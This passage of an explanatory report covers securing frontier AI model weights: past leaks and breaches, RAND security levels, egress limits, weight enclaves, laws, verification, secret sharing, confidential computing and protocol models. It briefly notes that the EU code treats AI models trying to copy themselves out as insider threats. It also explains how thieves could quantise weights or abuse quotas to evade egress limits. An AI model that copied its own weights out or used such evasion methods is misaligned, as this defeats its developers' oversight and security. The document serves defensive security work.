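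The second leak, in 2024, involved a model from Mistral, a French company that publishes its smaller models and sells access to its larger ones. The model, known as Miqu, was similar to Mistral Medium, which the company sold. Mistral's chief executive said the company had distributed the model quite openly to customers, and that an "overenthusiastic employee" of one of them had uploaded it anonymously to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

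Both leaks fit the weakest-copy argument, since each model leaked from a recipient and nobody had to break into the company. They also fit the expectation that a leak becomes more likely as the number of recipients grows. Even if a company can be 99.5% sure of each recipient, a leak is about 99% likely once it has given the weights to 1,000 of them. But neither company was trying hard to keep its model secret, so the leaks are weak evidence of how a well-guarded copy would fare. Nevo doesn't consider them the kind of event that worries him.

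There is less evidence about deliberate theft. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They presumably did not count the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, in which people with legitimate access passed the files on. No frontier laboratory appears to have confirmed a theft of its weights between then and mid-November 2026.

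The closest recent case is Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers and specialises in open models, whose weights anyone can download. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October. In the second, criminals broke into a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines, and on 24 October they used that access to reach the machines.

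Accounts differ on what the intruders reached. Greig lists billing information, datasets and "other AI-related data". The Russian business site Инк, citing the company's statement of 9 November, includes model weights, as does Seyfferth (2026) in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*. According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the first intrusion had also reached some partly built models. None of these accounts identifies the models' owners. The models may have been customers' fine-tuned versions of open models, in which case the intruders stole weights, but not a frontier laboratory's most valuable ones.

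The Fireworks case supports both arguments about copies. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of its users' coding sessions. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* explains that the attacker used this key to copy the records, some of which contained passwords and other credentials. He used these to get into other Cursor systems, and on 29 October he planted a tampered program in Cursor's marketplace. David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the attacker also read drivers' licence data in a separate cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, without setting off its alerts. The data Cursor and Uber had opened to Fireworks was their weakest copy, and Fireworks was also a single store where one intruder could find the data and keys of many companies.

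Other attackers have gained the use of a model, or copied some of its abilities, without taking the weights. Greig reports that criminals have hijacked companies' paid accounts with AI services, in some cases running up charges of more than $100,000 in a day. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning from US agencies that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models by distillation. The number of copies of the weights does not affect a laboratory's exposure to either kind of attack, because both work through the interface that customers use.

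The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. Suppose that five laboratories have each held models worth stealing for three years, with no known theft in those 15 laboratory-years. If the true risk were 18% a year for each laboratory, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of no thefts, since 0.82^15 is about 0.05. The record is therefore compatible with both the illustrative 2% and a rate nine times as high. It also leaves out thefts that the victim never noticed or chose not to disclose. If half of all thefts stayed hidden, the same record would be compatible with a rate of 36%.

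## What do security standards say about where weights may be kept?

The record of thefts is too short to show how many copies of a model can safely be kept, so laboratories have to rely on expert judgement. The most detailed public source is still RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. For each security level, it describes a benchmark system, including where the weights may be kept. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND intends the benchmarks for judging how much protection a set of measures gives, and does not certify anyone against them.

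### From servers to isolated networks

To meet SL2, a laboratory must keep weights only on servers with access control and encryption, never on laptops. RAND calls centralising the copies critical even at this level, because many other controls depend on it. Researchers may still copy weights to another server on the internal network, and the laboratory need not track each copy, but it must either block copies that break the rules or search for them regularly. Any laboratory that still had weights on researchers' laptops in 2025, as Thiergart said some did, was therefore below SL2.

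At SL3, staff can no longer make copies on their own. The laboratory keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, for example one each for training, research and serving. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve any additional full copy, say for a new data centre. The machines that hold the weights may not run less secure software or serve other organisations, which rules out ordinary shared cloud servers. A laboratory that uses a cloud has to rent a network reserved for sensitive data. RAND's example is AWS GovCloud, which Amazon keeps separate from its standard service.

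SL3 also prevents authorised users from reading the weight file directly, since anyone who can read it can copy it. They have to work in one of three ways:

- through functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer
- on a server where they can run any code they like but can take out very little data
- on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave

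The security team has to choose the functions carefully. If a function returns even a single weight, a thief could call it a trillion times to collect the weights. According to RAND, many existing debugging and interpretability tools would fail all three tests because they give the user the full weights.

At SL4, the weights must be kept in protected setups physically separate from other systems. A setup can be one machine or a whole data centre. Every connection out of a setup must have a speed limit built into the hardware, such as a cable with limited capacity, and must pass through simple, specialised chips that accept only requests to run or train the model. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service could meet these conditions, though a custom one might. The laboratory would need at least a separate room for its machines.

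RAND also rules out any third-party access at SL4. OpenAI's delivery of o3 to Los Alamos would break this rule, since staff there control access to the copy. The rule seems too broad here, because a nuclear weapons laboratory may well guard the weights better than an AI company could.

SL5 allows two kinds of storage. One is a completely isolated network. Data leaves it only rarely, on small storage devices, after several people have reviewed it. RAND expects laboratories to train models on this network and to do any research there that needs direct access to the weights. The other is a sealed device modelled on a hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box in which organisations keep their most valuable encryption keys. The device would store the weights and could run or fine-tune the model, but its hardware would prevent it from outputting the weights.

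RAND expects laboratories at SL5 to use these devices for all serving, including on customers' premises. A laboratory could then have thousands of copies in dozens of places, as long as each was in a sealed device. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and left several design problems open, such as how to copy weights safely from one device to another when demand rises.

RAND's advice to centralise weights is therefore more about how they are managed than where they are kept. Even SL4 explicitly allows several protected setups, each with its own copy, and they could be on different continents. RAND sets no maximum number of setups. The main limit is cost, because at SL4 the laboratory has to pay for guards, special hardware and monitoring wherever it keeps a copy.

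### How much data may leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. It works because weights are very large, while the results researchers need are usually small. Even a thief who gets past every other defence can take the weights out no faster than the cap allows.

One of RAND's examples for SL3 is a server that lets out 400 KB an hour. RAND reckons that a person can read no more than about 100 bits a second, which is 45 KB an hour, so this is about nine times what one researcher could read. Over a year it comes to

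400 KB × 8,760 hours ≈ 3.5 GB

For a 1 TB model, that is 0.35% of the weights a year, which is within RAND's suggested limit of 1% a year. At that rate, a thief would need 285 years to copy the whole model.

RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 GB a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50. One researcher could then take out 12 GB a year and would need 83 years to steal the model. But the 50 accounts together could take out

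50 × 1 GB × 12 months = 600 GB

This is 60% of the model each year, or sixty times the suggested limit of 1%. RAND argues that theft would be slow even if several researchers used their full quotas, which is true of two or three dishonest employees. But an intruder who took over the system that manages the accounts could use all 50 quotas and copy the whole model in 20 months. The laboratory therefore has to cap the total as well as each account. To stay within the limit, the 50 researchers would have to share 10 GB a year, or about 17 MB a month each.

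A thief may also need much less than the full file. RAND points out that models still perform decently if each weight is rounded to 4 bits, a quarter of the usual 16. An intruder who can run code on the server can do this rounding before he takes anything out. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, in which only some parts of the model process each token, and RAND thinks that stealing a quarter of such a model might be enough to gain dangerous capabilities. For a 1 TB model with 16-bit weights, the time to steal it would be:

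| What the thief takes | Size | At 3.5 GB a year | At 50 GB a year | At 600 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 1 TB | 285 years | 20 years | 20 months |
| All weights, rounded to 4 bits | 250 GB | 71 years | 5 years | 5 months |
| A quarter of the rounded weights | 62.5 GB | 18 years | 15 months | 38 days |

RAND advises laboratories to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its file size, and preferably less, because thieves may find further ways to shrink it. A factor of ten is a modest allowance, since the two reductions in the table already make the model sixteen times smaller.

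The middle column of times corresponds to RAND's example limit for SL4, 5% of the weights a year. This limit applies to all connections out of a protected setup, whereas the SL3 limit applies only where researchers can run their own code. At 5% a year, moving the weights out would take 20 years at full size, but two years at an effective size of 100 GB. RAND says more research is needed to set the limit accurately.

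If a laboratory has 20 setups and each may send out 5% of the weights a year, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a different 5% from each and have the complete model within a year. The laboratory should therefore divide a single annual limit among its setups, so each additional copy of the weights reduces the amount of data the other setups can send.

At SL5, RAND allows up to 50 GB of data to leave the isolated network each month, or 600 GB a year. That is twelve times the SL4 limit for a 1 TB model, but people have to approve each removal, and each storage device can hold at most a hundredth of the weights. To steal the 250 GB version, a thief would have to get at least 25 devices past the reviewers over at least five months.

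Limits for checkpoints need to be based on the size of the weights inside them, because a thief can leave the optimizer state behind. An annual limit of 5% of our 14 TB checkpoint would let out 700 GB, which is 35% of the 2 TB of weights.

Egress limits also become less useful if small models become dangerous, and RAND accepts that they may then stop working. At 400 KB an hour, a thief could steal a 20 GB model in less than six years, or in 17 months if they first rounded the weights to 4 bits.

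The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to combine with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. Much depends on which work they had in mind. A researcher who wants a few graphs and test scores a day can easily manage with 400 KB an hour, but a public service can't. For a 1 TB model, a limit of 5% of the model's size per year allows about 1.6 KB a second, or 400 tokens a second at four bytes each. If each user receives 30 tokens a second, the setup can serve about 13 people at once. Compressing the text would help, but not nearly enough to serve millions of users.

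So the supporters seem right about research and the critics right about commercial serving, at least until someone builds the sealed devices. It is harder to judge whether the limits would stop a capable state, which might find a channel they do not cover, such as a storage device that an employee carries out. RAND suggests testing for such gaps at SL4 by running a program inside the setup that keeps trying to contact the internet. The experts also disagreed about the upper levels. Some believed that SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

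### Weight enclaves

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft SL5 standard, has worked out RAND's isolated network in more detail. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the project's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the group as a collaboration of about 50 people from AI laboratories, government, data centre companies and chip makers. The group aims to give laboratories the option of reaching SL5, which current best practice does not achieve. The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that a laboratory could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

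The draft applies to "covered models", which a laboratory itself has designated as needing SL5. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Their protected network therefore has no connection to the internet. A laboratory could keep serving weaker models from commercial clouds, but if it also put a covered model there, a thief could steal that copy without breaking into the protected network.

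A laboratory's network may include weight enclaves at several facilities, each with its own copy of the weights, but the enclaves may not have direct network connections to each other. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave. To send more than that to another enclave, the laboratory must put the data on encrypted drives and transport them under guard.

The rules are less strict for the rest of the protected network, where researchers work without direct access to the weights. Its facilities may be connected over long distances, but each connection must have at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues require different suppliers so that a flaw in one device does not expose the data.

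Thiergart and colleagues don't specify how low the limit on an enclave should be, because it depends on the attacker and the size of the model. They suggest several ways to stay under a low limit. The laboratory can put systems that need a lot of the model's output inside the enclave, remove the model's intermediate reasoning from each answer, or send out only a summary of many results. A covered model could also write a short plan for an experiment and leave a less capable model outside the enclave to carry it out. These methods suit research better than commercial serving, where customers want the whole answer.

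The rules conflict with training across several sites. Earlier, we estimated that two sites would need a link of about 3.5 terabits a second to exchange the trillion-parameter model's gradients after every step. The same link could carry the full 2 TB of weights in under five seconds. A speed limit high enough for the gradients is therefore too high to prevent theft of the weights, so the laboratory has to train inside one enclave or make the sites communicate far less often.

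Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) could exchange gradients once a day on physical drives. A daily exchange would replace about 64 exchanges in the reinforcement learning run in *FlashNext-RL*, which took 22.4 minutes a step, compared with nearly 19,000 in ordinary training at 4.58 seconds a step. Nobody has shown that a frontier model would train well this way. Two sites would also need 730 guarded deliveries a year, one in each direction every day. The 2 TB of gradients would fit on one drive, so the difficulty would be the delay and the number of trips.

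Thiergart and colleagues list the conflict as an open question and ask for evidence. They are unsure whether even several encryption devices in series could protect a long-distance connection between enclaves against attack by the most capable states. If not, a laboratory at SL5 may have to do each large training run at one site, where the available power would limit the size of the run. Some laboratories would probably refuse to accept this while competitors trained across several sites.

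In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that no existing facility can make full use of a frontier model and also defend it against a top-priority operation by a leading state. He proposes that the US government first pay for small pilot centres that run models but do not train them, and later for full-scale centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The pilot centres could take in a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it was dangerous. But by then the laboratory might have copied the weights to several clouds and research teams. Moving the model would protect it only if the laboratory could find and delete all those copies, so laboratories have good reason to track copies long before a model needs SL5.

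### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply. The experts who led its drafting expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the code.

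Companies that sign the code promise adequate cybersecurity for their models and physical infrastructure throughout each model's life, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The required measures depend on the company's "Security Goal". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders among them.

In the code, the European Commission defines "non-state external threats" as operations by the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million. This closely follows RAND's description of the criminal groups that an SL3 system should stop. The Commission's definition of insider threats includes accidental leaks and AI models that try to copy themselves out. To stop both kinds of threat, a company would need roughly SL3 security. If it followed RAND's benchmark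 for that level, it would have to keep its weights in a few centrally managed places. The code's glossary has no equivalent definition for state attackers.

The duty can also extend to research copies. When the European Commission refers to a model in discussing risk management, it generally means every version that contributes to the risk, such as versions with few or no safeguards. A laboratory therefore cannot meet its commitment by guarding only the version it sells.

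A company that signs has to protect a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A laboratory that keeps its retired models, as Anthropic does, could therefore have to protect them indefinitely. But the European Commission exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Claude Opus 3 is probably exempt already, since several open models now outperform it. The exemption makes sense for preventing misuse, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. It does not protect trade secrets, which the laboratory has its own reasons to guard.

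California's SB 53, a 2025 law, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says the framework must cover cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This includes sabotage, which RAND left out of its study. Developers must update the framework at least once a year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

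The Californian requirement lets the developer choose its practices. A laboratory could keep its weights in one place or across twenty clouds, but either way it would have to describe how it protects them and then follow that description. If it deliberately gave a copy to a cloud partner, the transfer would not be "unauthorized" under the requirement, however weak the partner's security.

New York's RAISE Act, at least in its original form, went further. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the bill that the legislature passed in 2025 as requiring "reasonable" cybersecurity protections. The state finalised the law in 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A duty to be reasonable lets the authorities act against a company that honestly describes poor security. But somebody has to decide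 what is reasonable, and a laboratory with dozens of copies of its weights could argue that it needs them to serve its customers. Benchmarks such as RAND's might help to settle such a dispute, although they are much weaker evidence at SL4 than at SL2 because RAND's experts disagreed.

### Sites that inspectors can check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check each other's compliance with any future agreement to limit the development or use of advanced AI. Part of its answer depends on where the weights are kept.

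If an agreement restricts how countries use a model, inspectors have to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart think it is promising to keep the weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitor that centre closely. This is much easier with two sites than with fifty. If the sites are in many countries, more governments have to cooperate. Scher and Thiergart make the same point about AI chips, which are easier to track if few countries have them.

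Egress limits could also help inspectors. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry the model's answers but not the gradients needed to train with other sites. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the laboratory's code. A laboratory that had already installed such limits to prevent theft could use them as part of its proof that it was not participating in a large distributed training run.

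However, inspectors can watch only the copies they know about. A 2 TB model fits on a small drive, and a hidden copy could run on two machines. Such a copy could serve few users and could not train a new frontier model, but it could help someone plan an attack. Inspectors therefore learn little from the number of declared sites unless they also have reason to believe that nobody has taken a copy since training began. Scher and Thiergart trust chip tracking more than searches for secret data centres. They warn that governments may have to monitor even fairly small centres, because distributed training could combine many of them into one large run.

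Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments gave them access, but most of the more technical methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart also note that an agreement may be unnecessary for a time if the United States keeps its lead through export controls and very strong security for its weights. It could then regulate its own laboratories without worrying that others would overtake them. Keeping the weights in a few secure places would be useful with or without an agreement.

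Inspections could weaken security. RAND advises laboratories at SL4 to keep important details of how they protect their weights secret, and a foreign inspector may work for the state most likely to steal the weights. Governments would have to agree on checks that reveal enough to build trust without showing an attacker where the defences are weak. Checking a cable's speed may meet this condition, since a physical limit still works when the attacker knows about it.

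## Can weights be split so that no single place holds a usable copy?

RAND and the draft SL5 standard both let each protected site hold a whole model, so a thief who breaks into one site can take the whole model. A laboratory could instead divide the weights among several holders, such as data centres under separate administrators, so that a thief would have to break into more than one to get a usable copy. How much this helps depends on how much a thief could learn from a single piece.

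### Shards and shares

Training systems already divide large models into shards because a single accelerator can't hold them. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), an early proposal for training models over the internet, describes two common methods. Pipeline parallelism gives each machine some of the model's layers. Fully sharded data parallelism also splits individual layers across machines.

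Either way, each shard reveals its own part of the file. A thief who takes seven of eight shards can probably train a substitute for the eighth for much less than the cost of a new model. Sharding also makes accidental loss more likely. If each of eight holders has a 5% yearly chance of losing its shard, the laboratory has a 34% yearly chance of losing at least one, which would leave it without a working model unless it kept another copy.

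Secret sharing avoids both problems. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the classic method in 1979. Its simplest form relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and the laboratory wants three shares, any two of which recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. The laboratory picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3x. The shares are the heights of the line at three points:

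- At x = 1, the height is 10.
- At x = 2, it is 13, which leaves a remainder of 2.
- At x = 3, it is 16, which leaves a remainder of 5.

The first and third holders can recover the secret together. Over the two steps from the first share to the third, the line changes by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so its slope is 3. Going back one step from the first share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

The first holder alone knows only that the line has height 10 at x = 1. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, or 4 with a slope of 6, and each of the other possible secrets also fits exactly one slope. Since the laboratory chose the slope at random, all eleven secrets remain as likely as they were before, and no amount of computing power would help the holder narrow them down. To require three shares instead of two, the laboratory would replace the line with a random parabola, which takes three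 points to determine.

To split a weight file, the laboratory would treat each byte as a separate secret with its own random slope, using a number system with 256 elements instead of 11. Each share is then as large as the file. No method could make the shares smaller without letting a single share reveal something about the file. Someone with one share knows nothing about the file but can recover all of it with a second, so the second share must supply as much information as the file contains.

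### How much a threshold helps

Take the same illustrative figures as for replicas: each holder has a 2% yearly chance of theft (p) and a 5% chance of loss (q), independent of the others. With three shares, any two of which suffice, the thief has to rob at least two holders. The laboratory loses the model only if at least two holders lose their shares. Therefore

chance of theft = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.12%

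chance of loss = 3q²(1 − q) + q³ ≈ 0.73%

In each formula, the first term is the chance that exactly two holders fail and the second is the chance that all three do. Other thresholds work in the same way:

| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of loss | Storage for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 2% | 5% | 2 TB |
| Two replicas | 4.0% | 0.25% | 4 TB |
| Three shares, any two suffice | 0.12% | 0.73% | 6 TB |
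| Three shares, all needed | 0.0008% | 14.3% | 6 TB |
| Five shares, any three suffice | 0.008% | 0.12% | 10 TB |

Two-of-three sharing carries less risk of both theft and loss than a single copy, which no number of replicas can achieve. But the threshold matters. Requiring all three shares would almost rule out theft while leaving the laboratory with a one in seven chance of losing the model within a year.

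These results depend on the holders failing independently. If a tenth of each risk came from a cause that affects every holder at once, the two-of-three figures would rise to 0.30% for theft and 1.1% for loss. The holders therefore need to be in separate administrative domains.

A thief can also collect shares over several years. Within ten years, each holder has an 18.3% chance of being robbed at least once, and the chance that a thief robs at least two of the three is 8.8%. Refreshing the shares regularly reduces this risk. In the example, the holders could add a random line that passes through zero, such as 5x, to the old line. The new line, 7 + 8x, has the same secret, but the shares are now 4, 1 and 9. A thief who combines the first holder's old share, 10, with the third holder's new share, 9, gets 5 instead of 7. If the holders refresh the shares every year and destroy the old ones,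 the ten-year risk falls from 8.8% to about 1.2%.

### Splitting the key instead of the file

Splitting whole files into shares takes a lot of storage and data transfer when the files are large or frequently used. Three shares of a 14 TB checkpoint would take up 42 TB, and a machine would have to fetch two of them, or 28 TB, before it could load the checkpoint. Engineers therefore usually encrypt the file once and split only the key. A 32-byte key produces three 32-byte shares, and the laboratory can keep as many encrypted copies of the file as it likes, since none of them is usable without two of the key's shares. The laboratory does have to trust the cipher, which it would not have to do if it split the file itself with Shamir's method.

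In *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993), Hugo Krawczyk proposed dispersing the encrypted file as well. For a two-of-three arrangement, the laboratory cuts the encrypted file into halves A and B. The first holder gets A, the second gets B, and the third gets a combination of the two, in which each bit records whether the corresponding bits of A and B differ. Anyone with the combination and one half can work out the other half. Each holder also gets a share of the key. For the 2 TB model, each piece is 1 TB and the total is 3 TB, which is half of what Shamir's method needs and less than two replicas.

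A weakness of key splitting for weights is that egress limits, which hinder the theft of large files, can't stop a 32-byte key from leaving. If a thief already has an encrypted copy, he needs only two small shares to open it. If the laboratory had split the file instead, he would have to get two shares totalling 4 TB past the limits. A laboratory should therefore guard encrypted copies nearly as carefully as plain ones. It also has to decide where the holders combine their shares, because whoever controls that machine can keep the whole key. Changing the key afterwards doesn't protect encrypted copies that have already been stolen.

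*Survivable Information Storage Systems* (Wylie and colleagues, 2000) examined these trade-offs in PASIS, a storage system developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper described each arrangement by three numbers: how many pieces there are, how many are needed to rebuild the file, and how many a thief needs to learn anything about it. Replicas, shards and shares can all be described this way. The paper did not find one best setting. Requiring readers to fetch more pieces makes theft harder, but it also makes reading slower and more likely to fail. If the system stores more pieces, the file survives more failures but takes up more space, and the thief has more targets.

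POTSHARDS, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, was designed for archives that must keep data secret for decades (Storer, Greenan and colleagues, 2007). It avoids encryption because a thief could copy an encrypted file and wait until someone broke the cipher, and because owners lose keys. Instead, it spreads shares of the data across separately managed archives. An owner who lost the index would not know which shares belonged together, so each share includes a rough pointer to the area where the next one lies. The owner can search that area, but a thief would have to request so many shares that the archives would probably notice. The prototype recovered users' data from the shares alone and rebuilt an archive that had failed completely.

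For most weights, key splitting is the better choice, because a model is likely to be obsolete long before a good cipher fails. The POTSHARDS approach makes more sense for retired models that could still help someone build a weapon. A company that has promised to keep such models indefinitely could store the shares without much extra capacity. Shares of twenty 2 TB models would take up 120 TB, less than a tenth of what our example training run writes in a day. No frontier laboratory appears to have announced that it stores weights as shares, and laboratories rarely publish how they divide their keys.

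### Running a model from its pieces

The main objection to all these schemes is that they protect a model only while nobody is using it, because the laboratory has to reassemble the file before it can run the model. The earlier serving example had 1,000 complete copies in accelerators' memory, and a thief would go after one of those rather than the divided archive. The newest model is usually the most valuable and is also the most constantly in use, so splitting is best suited to backups, retired models and old checkpoints.

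Computers can do some arithmetic directly on shares. Suppose 7 is a weight that the model has to multiply by an input of 2. Each holder doubles its own share, modulo 11, which turns 10, 2 and 5 into 9, 4 and 10. The first and third holders can then recover 3, the remainder when 14 is divided by 11, without either having seen the weight. But a model also has to multiply secret numbers by one another and apply other functions to the results, and the holders must exchange messages to do that. A large model needs an enormous number of these operations for every token. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) rejects cryptographic methods because they would require too much computing and communication at scale.

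A more practical way to protect a model in use is to reassemble it inside hardware that prevents even the laboratory's own administrators from reading it. Another is to divide the work of running the model so that no single machine needs the whole model.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps data in a protected area of a chip while a program works on it. The chip first produces a signed statement of which code it has loaded, which is called attestation. The key management system checks this statement and releases the decryption key only to approved code. That code then decrypts the weights inside the protected area, and the chip encrypts the results before the host computer can read them. Someone who has taken over the host's operating system sees only encrypted data.

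Jain and colleagues give an added delay of about 10 to 20%, which is tolerable because a laboratory can compensate by buying more chips. The gaps in protection are more serious. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on Blackwell, Nvidia's generation of accelerators that includes the B200, memory isolation and code checking both depend on a protected area in the host's main processor. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose the weights even if the accelerator had none. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. This is a problem for a laboratory that rents machines, because the cloud company's staff can physically reach them.

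Signed code can also leak data when an attacker combines several approved operations. One operation might copy numbers from one part of memory to another, and a second might send out whatever is in the new location. Thiergart and colleagues know of no current accelerator that prevents such combinations, but they see two promising approaches. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does not trust the host's processor and checks both the tasks and their order. A laboratory could instead run only a few large programs that it has checked separately and in combination. This would not require the chip maker's help, but it would make the laboratory's own software more complicated.

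According to *AI Security Priorities*, Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring confidential computing to serving on Azure, and Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on AWS. Google plans the same for its own cloud. It isn't clear how much of these companies' serving already uses confidential computing. Most of the work concerns serving rather than training, although a late checkpoint contains nearly everything a thief would want from the finished model. Practical obstacles include the lack of a common industry format for attestation and the difficulty of investigating an incident inside a protected area that the security team can't look into.

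Confidential computing is worth using to protect against a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the host, but it does not yet justify putting a model in a building where a capable state could gain physical access to the machines.

### Secure weight modules

A secure weight module is the sealed device that RAND proposed for holding and running a model at SL5. *AI Security Priorities* ranks it eighth in importance among the field's projects, four places below confidential computing. Even the best confidential computing systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. A module would have no operating system or drivers and could not run general programs. Its hardware would accept only a short list of requests, such as running the model on a given input. Because the device would be much simpler than an ordinary accelerator, engineers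 might be able to prove mathematically that it has certain security properties.

One proposed design divides the memory on the chip in two. The laboratory writes the weights into the first part once, and the second part holds inputs, intermediate values and outputs. Fixed wiring between the two lets the chip compute with the weights but never copy them into the second part. A separate monitor checks for invalid operations. The module containing the chip would also have to resist attackers who open the case or measure its power consumption. Hardware security modules already resist such attacks, but they protect relatively simple circuits, while this design would have to protect what is effectively a full-size accelerator.

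Nobody has built such a module yet. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and a complete module is probably several years from production. The often-quoted slowdown of less than 10% is a design target and has not been measured. Our 2 TB model needs at least 11 accelerators, so either one sealed case would have to hold them all or several modules would have to exchange data over protected links.

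Even a perfect module could not stop distillation, though it could make distillation harder by returning only the most likely tokens, hiding the model's intermediate reasoning or adding noise. Each of these makes the answers less useful to honest customers. An inference-only module wouldn't protect weights during training, because training changes them at every step.

A laboratory with working modules would have little need to split weights among sites. It would go back to storing full copies, each in a device from which the weights are very hard to steal.

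### Training a model that no participant holds

Pluralis Research, which develops ways to train models over the internet, has gone furthest in dividing a model that is in use, and calls the results "protocol models". The model's layers form a series of stages, and each participant's machine holds only one stage. Coordinating machines called trainers, which hold no weights, pass each batch of text through the stages and then pass the corrections back through them. Several machines hold replicas of each stage, so training continues when one leaves.

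The first difficulty is the amount of data that passes between stages. In the largest public run, each token was represented by 5,120 numbers at every boundary. A 4,096-token passage therefore produced about 671 megabits, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second home connection. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) reduced this by a factor of up to 100. They restrict certain weights so that the part of the data that depends on them always lies in a small, known subset of the possible directions. A machine only has to send its data's position within that subset, much as one number can describe a train's position on a known track instead of three. The next machine can reconstruct the original data exactly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model across four regions of the world with this method, and it learned about as well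 as one trained over data-centre connections.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report a larger test that was open to the public. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. To keep replicas of a stage from drifting apart, the system averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, which covered all the weights once every 400 steps. The run processed tokens at 63% of the rate of a conventional cluster of Nvidia H100 accelerators with the same computing power.

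This is impressive for home internet connections, but the model was tiny by frontier standards. It had less than a hundredth of the parameters of our trillion-parameter example, and its training used about 3 × 10²² operations, less than 1/300 of the threshold at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models should be easier to train this way. If the number of values per token doubles, the traffic between stages doubles but the computing within each stage quadruples, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. But a larger model may also need more stages, each of which adds a delay, and the argument remains untested at frontier scale.

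The run also did not meet the claim that no single party ever has the full weights. Outside contributors never had them, because they could join only the five middle stages. But Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, kept four of its own machines in each middle stage, and saved checkpoints of the stages to cloud storage, so it could have assembled the whole model at any time. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run still depended on specific Pluralis machines. A laboratory that divided a model among its own data centres would have the same problem unless it also put each stage's machines and checkpoints under a separate administrator.

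A dishonest contributor can collect stages one at a time by leaving and rejoining under new names. With random placement, seeing all five middle stages would take about 11 joins on average, which would hardly stand out among 669. Weights change slowly late in training, so pieces collected on different days might still fit together well enough to be useful.

Long and colleagues propose making old pieces incompatible with new ones, much as refreshing does for shares. Suppose the first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, for a total of 30. At a set time, the two machines agree on a random number, say 2. The first changes its weight to 12, the second changes its weight to 2.5, and both delete the 2. Later they repeat this with 4, giving 48 and 0.625. The product is still 30, but a thief who combines the old 12 with the new 0.625 gets 7.5. In a real model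 the random number is a large matrix, with 2,048 rows and columns in one test, which is far too large to guess. Participants who leave must wait for two changes before rejoining, because someone present for consecutive versions could work out how the two fit together.

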